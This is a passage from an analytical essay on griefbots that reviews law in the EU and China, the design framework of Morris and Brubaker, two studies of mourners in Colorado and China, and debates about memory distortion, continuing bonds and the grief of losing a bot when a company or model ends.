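The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, does not cover the dead, although member states can make their own rules for them. It does cover living people's data, including what a mourner types to a griefbot and, in principle, what living friends once wrote to the person who died. Kneese's point about relationships therefore has more legal support in Europe than her point about the dead person's consent. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system but has no specific rules for griefbots. In October 2026 Denmark's culture minister announced a bill that would give citizens automatic rights over their likeness and voice, as World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* reports.

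China's Civil Code gives the family a more direct role by allowing a dead person's spouse, children and parents to sue over misuse of the person's name, image or privacy, even if the likeness has no commercial value. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator proposed to stop human-like AI services from simulating an elderly user's relatives. Some customers of the Chinese company Super Brain have used its replicas, which can phone or video-call family members, to avoid telling an older relative about a death.

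### Replies from a founder and two designers

Harrison denies that companies like his turn the dead into commodities. He points to the "predatory nature" of the existing funeral trade and says that people can talk to a free version of their replica. The comparison is partly fair, because people have long paid for help with death, and nobody thinks it immoral to profit from selling a coffin. But the funeral trade's bad behaviour does not excuse his, and his company approached funeral homes as possible partners when it launched. A funeral is also a single purchase, whereas a griefbot company holds the mourner's conversations for as long as the relationship lasts.

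Free access removes the charge, but You, Only Virtual still holds its users' data. There is no evidence that it sells the data or shows users adverts. However, a company that charges nothing must still pay for its servers, and Quinn's remarks show how others in the industry have considered raising the money.

Morris, of Google DeepMind, and Brubaker, of the University of Colorado Boulder, offer a more substantial reply. They write about the "generative ghost", a replica that can compose new material and perhaps carry out tasks, and they set out seven choices that a designer has to make.

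| Design choice | Options | Bearing on consent |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The person represented makes the bot (first-party), or somebody else does (third-party) | A third party may or may not have the person's permission |
| Deployment timeline | It starts before death or after it | A living person can test and correct it |
| Anthropomorphism | It speaks as the dead person ("reincarnation") or about them ("representation") | Speaking about them claims less authority |
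| Multiplicity | One bot or several | Separate bots can keep a secret from one audience |
| Cutoff date | It stays fixed or goes on changing | A changing bot may drift from what the person agreed to |
| Embodiment | Purely virtual, or with a body such as a robot or a mixed-reality avatar | A lifelike body may make it easier to mistake for the person |
| Representee | A human or a non-human, such as a pet | The problem of permission mainly concerns humans |

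Provenance most directly answers the first part of Kneese's argument, because people who make their own replicas while planning for death can delete what they want to keep private, set limits on paid work and say when the bot should end. Morris and Brubaker also suggest different policies for private individuals and public figures, and for people long dead and those whose close relatives are still alive. Separate bots for a spouse and for colleagues partly answer her point about relationships, since the bot for colleagues need not include anything about the marriage. A "representation" might have said that Pelkey's sister believed he was a forgiving man, which would have been true and much harder to mistake for testimony.

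The proposals do far less to constrain the company. Morris and Brubaker say that policymakers may need to decide whether a service that closes must hand over its data or models, and how survivors can end a bot. Their paper offers no answers that would bind a company. A first-party replica on a company's servers is still subject to that company's terms, as Fredbot was to Google's.

One of their safeguards would even increase the company's access. They suggest that a bot could monitor a mourner for signs of overuse and respond by cutting its hours or recommending professional help. That might protect somebody who is struggling, but it requires software to analyse a grieving person's behaviour, and Kneese's objection to Alexa was that companies would use mourning to do that. The safeguard would be easier to accept if the analysis stayed on the mourner's device, or if the law barred the company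 from using it for anything else.

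## What studies of mourners show about griefbots and grief

Kneese has said much less about how griefbots affect mourners than about the companies that run them. In the Cleveland Review of Books interview, she said a simulation "might offer comfort" to some people facing a loss or their own death. She also asked whether the dead person's loved ones would be comfortable with this use of the data, and raised "the problem of grieving a second time" when a short-lived company or technology fails. She called the idea of parents making deepfakes of their dead children "macabre", but gave it as an example of a hard decision for platforms and did not call for a ban.

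These are a media scholar's judgements, and Kneese has not run a clinical trial or tested griefbots on users. Her most recent known comment, made more than a year after the last firmly dated entry in the record above, does not concern grief either. In a radio piece, KALW (2025) played a reporter's conversation with a home-made chatbot that kept answering in two tones at once, and Kneese explained that it was "kind of glitching out".

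### An hour in Colorado

For *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 adults through social media and referrals. All had lost a relative or close friend and were willing to talk to an AI version of that person.

The researchers built each bot from only a short survey, in which the participant described the dead person's character and way of speaking. One researcher gave this description to GPT-4. During the session, the same researcher copied the participant's messages into ChatGPT, lightly edited the replies and entered them into a Zoom chat. Participants met this researcher at the start, so they were not deceived. Replies took 60 to 90 seconds on average. Everyone had two conversations of about 20 minutes each, one with a first-person "reincarnation" and one with a third-person "representation", the two options in Morris and Brubaker's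 framework. Brubaker also co-wrote the study.

Metzger (2026) reports in *Artificial resurrection* that the participants were largely positive, which surprised the team, who had expected the bots to seem "creepy". Participants generally found the first-person bot more compelling. One woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the bot for keeping the promise. A woman who had lost her mother preferred the third-person version because the first-person one was "almost too real".

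The third-person version did not reliably keep participants emotionally distant. In several sessions, they began calling it "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself as speaking about their relative. Designers should therefore expect less protection from "representation" than Morris and Brubaker's framework might suggest.

The study supports Kneese's concession that a simulation can comfort some people, at least for an hour. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* went further, suggesting in its headline that the technology can provide "comfort and closure". But Manning and colleagues did not measure participants' grief before or after the session, or follow up with them later. They also had no comparison group, so an hour with old photographs or a sympathetic friend might have helped as much.

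Few of the participants were newly bereaved, since 12 of the 16 had lost the person at least three years earlier. Ten chose a grandparent, and nobody chose a partner or a child, so the results are weak evidence about recent widows. The paper is inconsistent about whom some participants had lost. It lists the woman who spoke of closure as mourning her grandmother, but elsewhere it calls the dead relative her mother and then her sister. This is a real weakness because the paper concludes that a mourner's particular relationship with the dead person matters more than any feature of the design.

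### Months of use in China

In the Fudan study, *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people who already used griefbots. Each interview lasted 40 minutes to an hour. The participants had been using griefbots for one month to two years, half of them for six months or less. Most had made their own, and 17 used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, alone or with other software.

The mourners put a lot of work into these bots. One woman wrote out a timeline of her relationship with her boyfriend, and others supplied favourite phrases or voice recordings. They corrected the bots' mistakes ("Dad, you never used to talk to me this way") or excused them. One man decided that his uncle's bot forgot things because his uncle had been old.

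Most participants said the bot brought them emotional relief. A woman whose friend had told her to move on could talk to her grandfather's bot without wearing anybody out. Another felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said talking to the bot felt like being forgiven, and added, "I know it is not real, but it made me feel so better."

These accounts cover real use over months, which the Colorado sessions could not, but the selection of participants is a bigger problem. Li and Lan recruited on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning and accepted only people who had used a bot for at least a month. Anyone who tried one, found it upsetting and gave up within a week could not take part. The interviews show that some people find lasting comfort in a griefbot, but not what share of mourners would. One of the 26 participants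 was mourning a celebrity. Li and Lan acknowledge that their recruitment may explain the positive tone. They did no clinical assessment or follow-up.

Participants in both studies worried about dependence on the bots, though those in Colorado worried mostly about other people. One woman thought her brother, who was still angry about the death months later, could become addicted to questioning a bot about it. The worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction by people who had used the software for less than an hour.

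### The scarf and mnemonic distortion

The Fudan participant whose bot described a windy day and a refused scarf illustrates a different danger, which Helena Ward calls mnemonic distortion in a paper published by *Philosophy & Technology* on 3 November 2026. Ward uses the term to mean that a bot's false statements about the dead enter the mourner's own memory, so the mourner's idea of the person comes partly from the software.

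According to SmarterArticles, Ward argues that a griefbot uses the same voice whether it is repeating what the dead person wrote, extrapolating from it or inventing something. Ward compares this to a biography of an author the reader already knows well. If false passages are mixed in with true ones, the reader will tend to believe them because the parts they recognize are accurate. People also tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models, and grief can make it harder to think critically. Ward acknowledges that human memory is unreliable anyway, and holds that the risk depends on how a company designs the bot.

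The scarf fits this account well, since a grandmother might easily scold a child about one. But the participant doubted the story, so her case shows only how distortion could begin. To show that distortion had occurred, the researchers would have needed to return later and find that she now remembered the scarf.

Chatbots can create false memories in other settings. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated witness interviews in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. According to the abstract, which Belshaw quotes in *So far, so dystopian*, 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, including five that the researchers had written to mislead them. Those who talked to a generative chatbot formed over three times as many immediate false memories as the control group, and the number had not fallen a week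 later. Because the questions were deliberately misleading, the rate probably does not apply to griefbots, but it is worrying that the false memories lasted.

In the Colorado study, Manning and colleagues found that participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. A single wrong word could spoil the effect. One woman's grandmother would have called her "mija" but would never have used the bot's other Spanish phrases. If mourners want a familiar tone rather than information, an invented fact may at first seem harmless.

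Ward answers that a generative bot makes new claims about the dead whatever the user wants from it. The Colorado conversations support this. Participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known, and a bot working from a short description could only make up the answers. Participants could catch a wrong endearment because they remembered how their grandmother talked, but they had no way to check a new story about her youth. The researchers did not check whether anyone later took such a story as fact. The study's set-up also gave the model few facts to get right, which may partly explain why accuracy seemed to matter so little.

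Mourners can also distort their own memories of the dead. One Fudan participant said she would "gradually forget" her father's stern and stubborn side. People do the same in eulogies, which last only minutes, but a bot can repeat the edited version every day.

Kneese is not known to have made Ward's argument, which does not depend on hers. A griefbot that ran perfectly for 50 years would have more time to alter a family's memories than one whose company failed after two years.

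### Continuing bonds

An older view of mourning, often attributed to Freud, holds that people recover by detaching themselves from the dead and forming new attachments. In 1996 the grief researchers Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman set out an alternative called "continuing bonds", in which a healthy mourner can keep a relationship with the dead person that changes as the mourner's own life changes. The mourner might visit a grave, for example, or ask what a father would have advised.

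In *Communing with the dead online* (2022), the philosophers Krueger and Osler argued that chatbots can support such a bond for some people. They point out that someone whose partner dies also loses what they call "habits of intimacy". A person who used to come home and complain about work loses the conversation, its calming effect and the sense of sharing the day. A bot that replies in the partner's style might restore part of each. Their evidence comes mainly from press interviews with people who used Eugenia Kuyda's bot of Roman Mazurenko. Mazurenko's mother was grateful for the bot and said it taught her things about her son, but some of his friends had strong reservations.

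Krueger and Osler also answer the philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben, who fear that mourners will use bots to replace the dead rather than remember them. Stokes thinks this would wrong the dead by treating them as a resource, and would imply that they were replaceable all along. Krueger and Osler reply that a bot has no life of its own to share, and that its users can feel this. They compare using one to knowingly playing make-believe, much like imagining a conversation with a dead friend.

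The Fudan interviews give this reply mixed support. The woman who felt forgiven by her grandmother's bot knew that it was not real, which fits make-believe. But a man who showed his grandfather's bot new photographs of his village described "a continuation of the relationship, as if the deceased were still alive". Campbell and Liu (2025), in *Can chatbots preserve our relationships with the dead?*, argue that a relationship with a bot cannot truly continue the old one, though it might support a continuing bond. Make-believe also does little to solve the problem of the scarf, because a mourner can know that she is talking to software and still wonder whether its story is true.

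If Krueger and Osler are right, it is a mistake to reject griefbots simply because they keep people attached to the dead. But their argument does little to answer Kneese, because they explicitly set aside the question of whether mourners can rely on the companies. They return to the companies only at the end, to warn that a business that earns more from longer use has a reason to prolong grief. The idea of continuing bonds even strengthens Kneese's case against hosted griefbots, because a mourner who wants a lifelong bond needs a bot that will last that long.

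### Relatives who object

Studies offer very little evidence on Kneese's question about other relatives. Some Colorado participants asked who should be allowed to create or use a family's bot, but Manning and colleagues left conflict within families to future research. In the Fudan study, privacy was part of the appeal, and some users hid their mourning from the people around them. Such secrecy may prevent arguments, but it also leaves the relatives' views unknown.

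Strangers can find griefbots offensive. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) quotes a Character.AI user who called a bot of a dead child "nasty as hell", and another who saw little difference between using such a bot and talking at a grave. These comments, like the mixed family reactions to the bots of Mazurenko and Anthony's cousin, make Kneese's concern plausible, but they don't show how often relatives object or whether the distress lasts.

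### Evidence on second loss

Neither study observed anyone losing a griefbot, so Kneese's warning about grieving twice remains untested. Li and Lan's interview guide included a question about whether users had considered stopping, but the paper does not report the answers. The closest case in the paper is a 20-year-old man who had talked to a ChatGPT version of a dead friend for a year. He feared being hurt again if he invested his emotions and then discovered that "it's just an AI", which could happen even while the service was running normally.

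The Colorado participants most feared that contact would never end, making it harder to say goodbye. This fear and the fear of a shutdown may both be justified, since the people who rely most on a bot probably have the most to lose when it closes.

Most of the Fudan participants used general-purpose chatbots rather than a griefbot start-up's product. They may therefore be more likely to lose a bot because the model changes than because a company goes bankrupt, and even a small change might be enough. In Colorado, a greeting that one man's stepfather would not have used spoiled the rest of the man's conversation with his stepfather's bot. "It was like, okay, that's not him anymore," he said.

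OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o and other models from ChatGPT in February 2026 caused losses of this kind on a large scale. Users who had become attached to GPT-4o protested, as they had when the company briefly withdrew it the previous August. Their reaction gives Kneese some indirect support, because it shows that people can miss a particular model even when its replacement is more capable. But they mostly missed an assistant or an invented companion rather than a griefbot. Losing a griefbot might be harder for a mourner because it repeats an earlier loss, or easier because the real death has already happened.

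Who decides when to stop may also matter. Séance AI intended its griefbot for short-term use to give a sense of closure, according to Undark (2024). A mourner who says goodbye to a bot when ready might feel very differently from one who learns from an email that it is gone. To find out, researchers would need to follow both groups and similar mourners who never used a griefbot for a year or more, measuring their grief at regular intervals.
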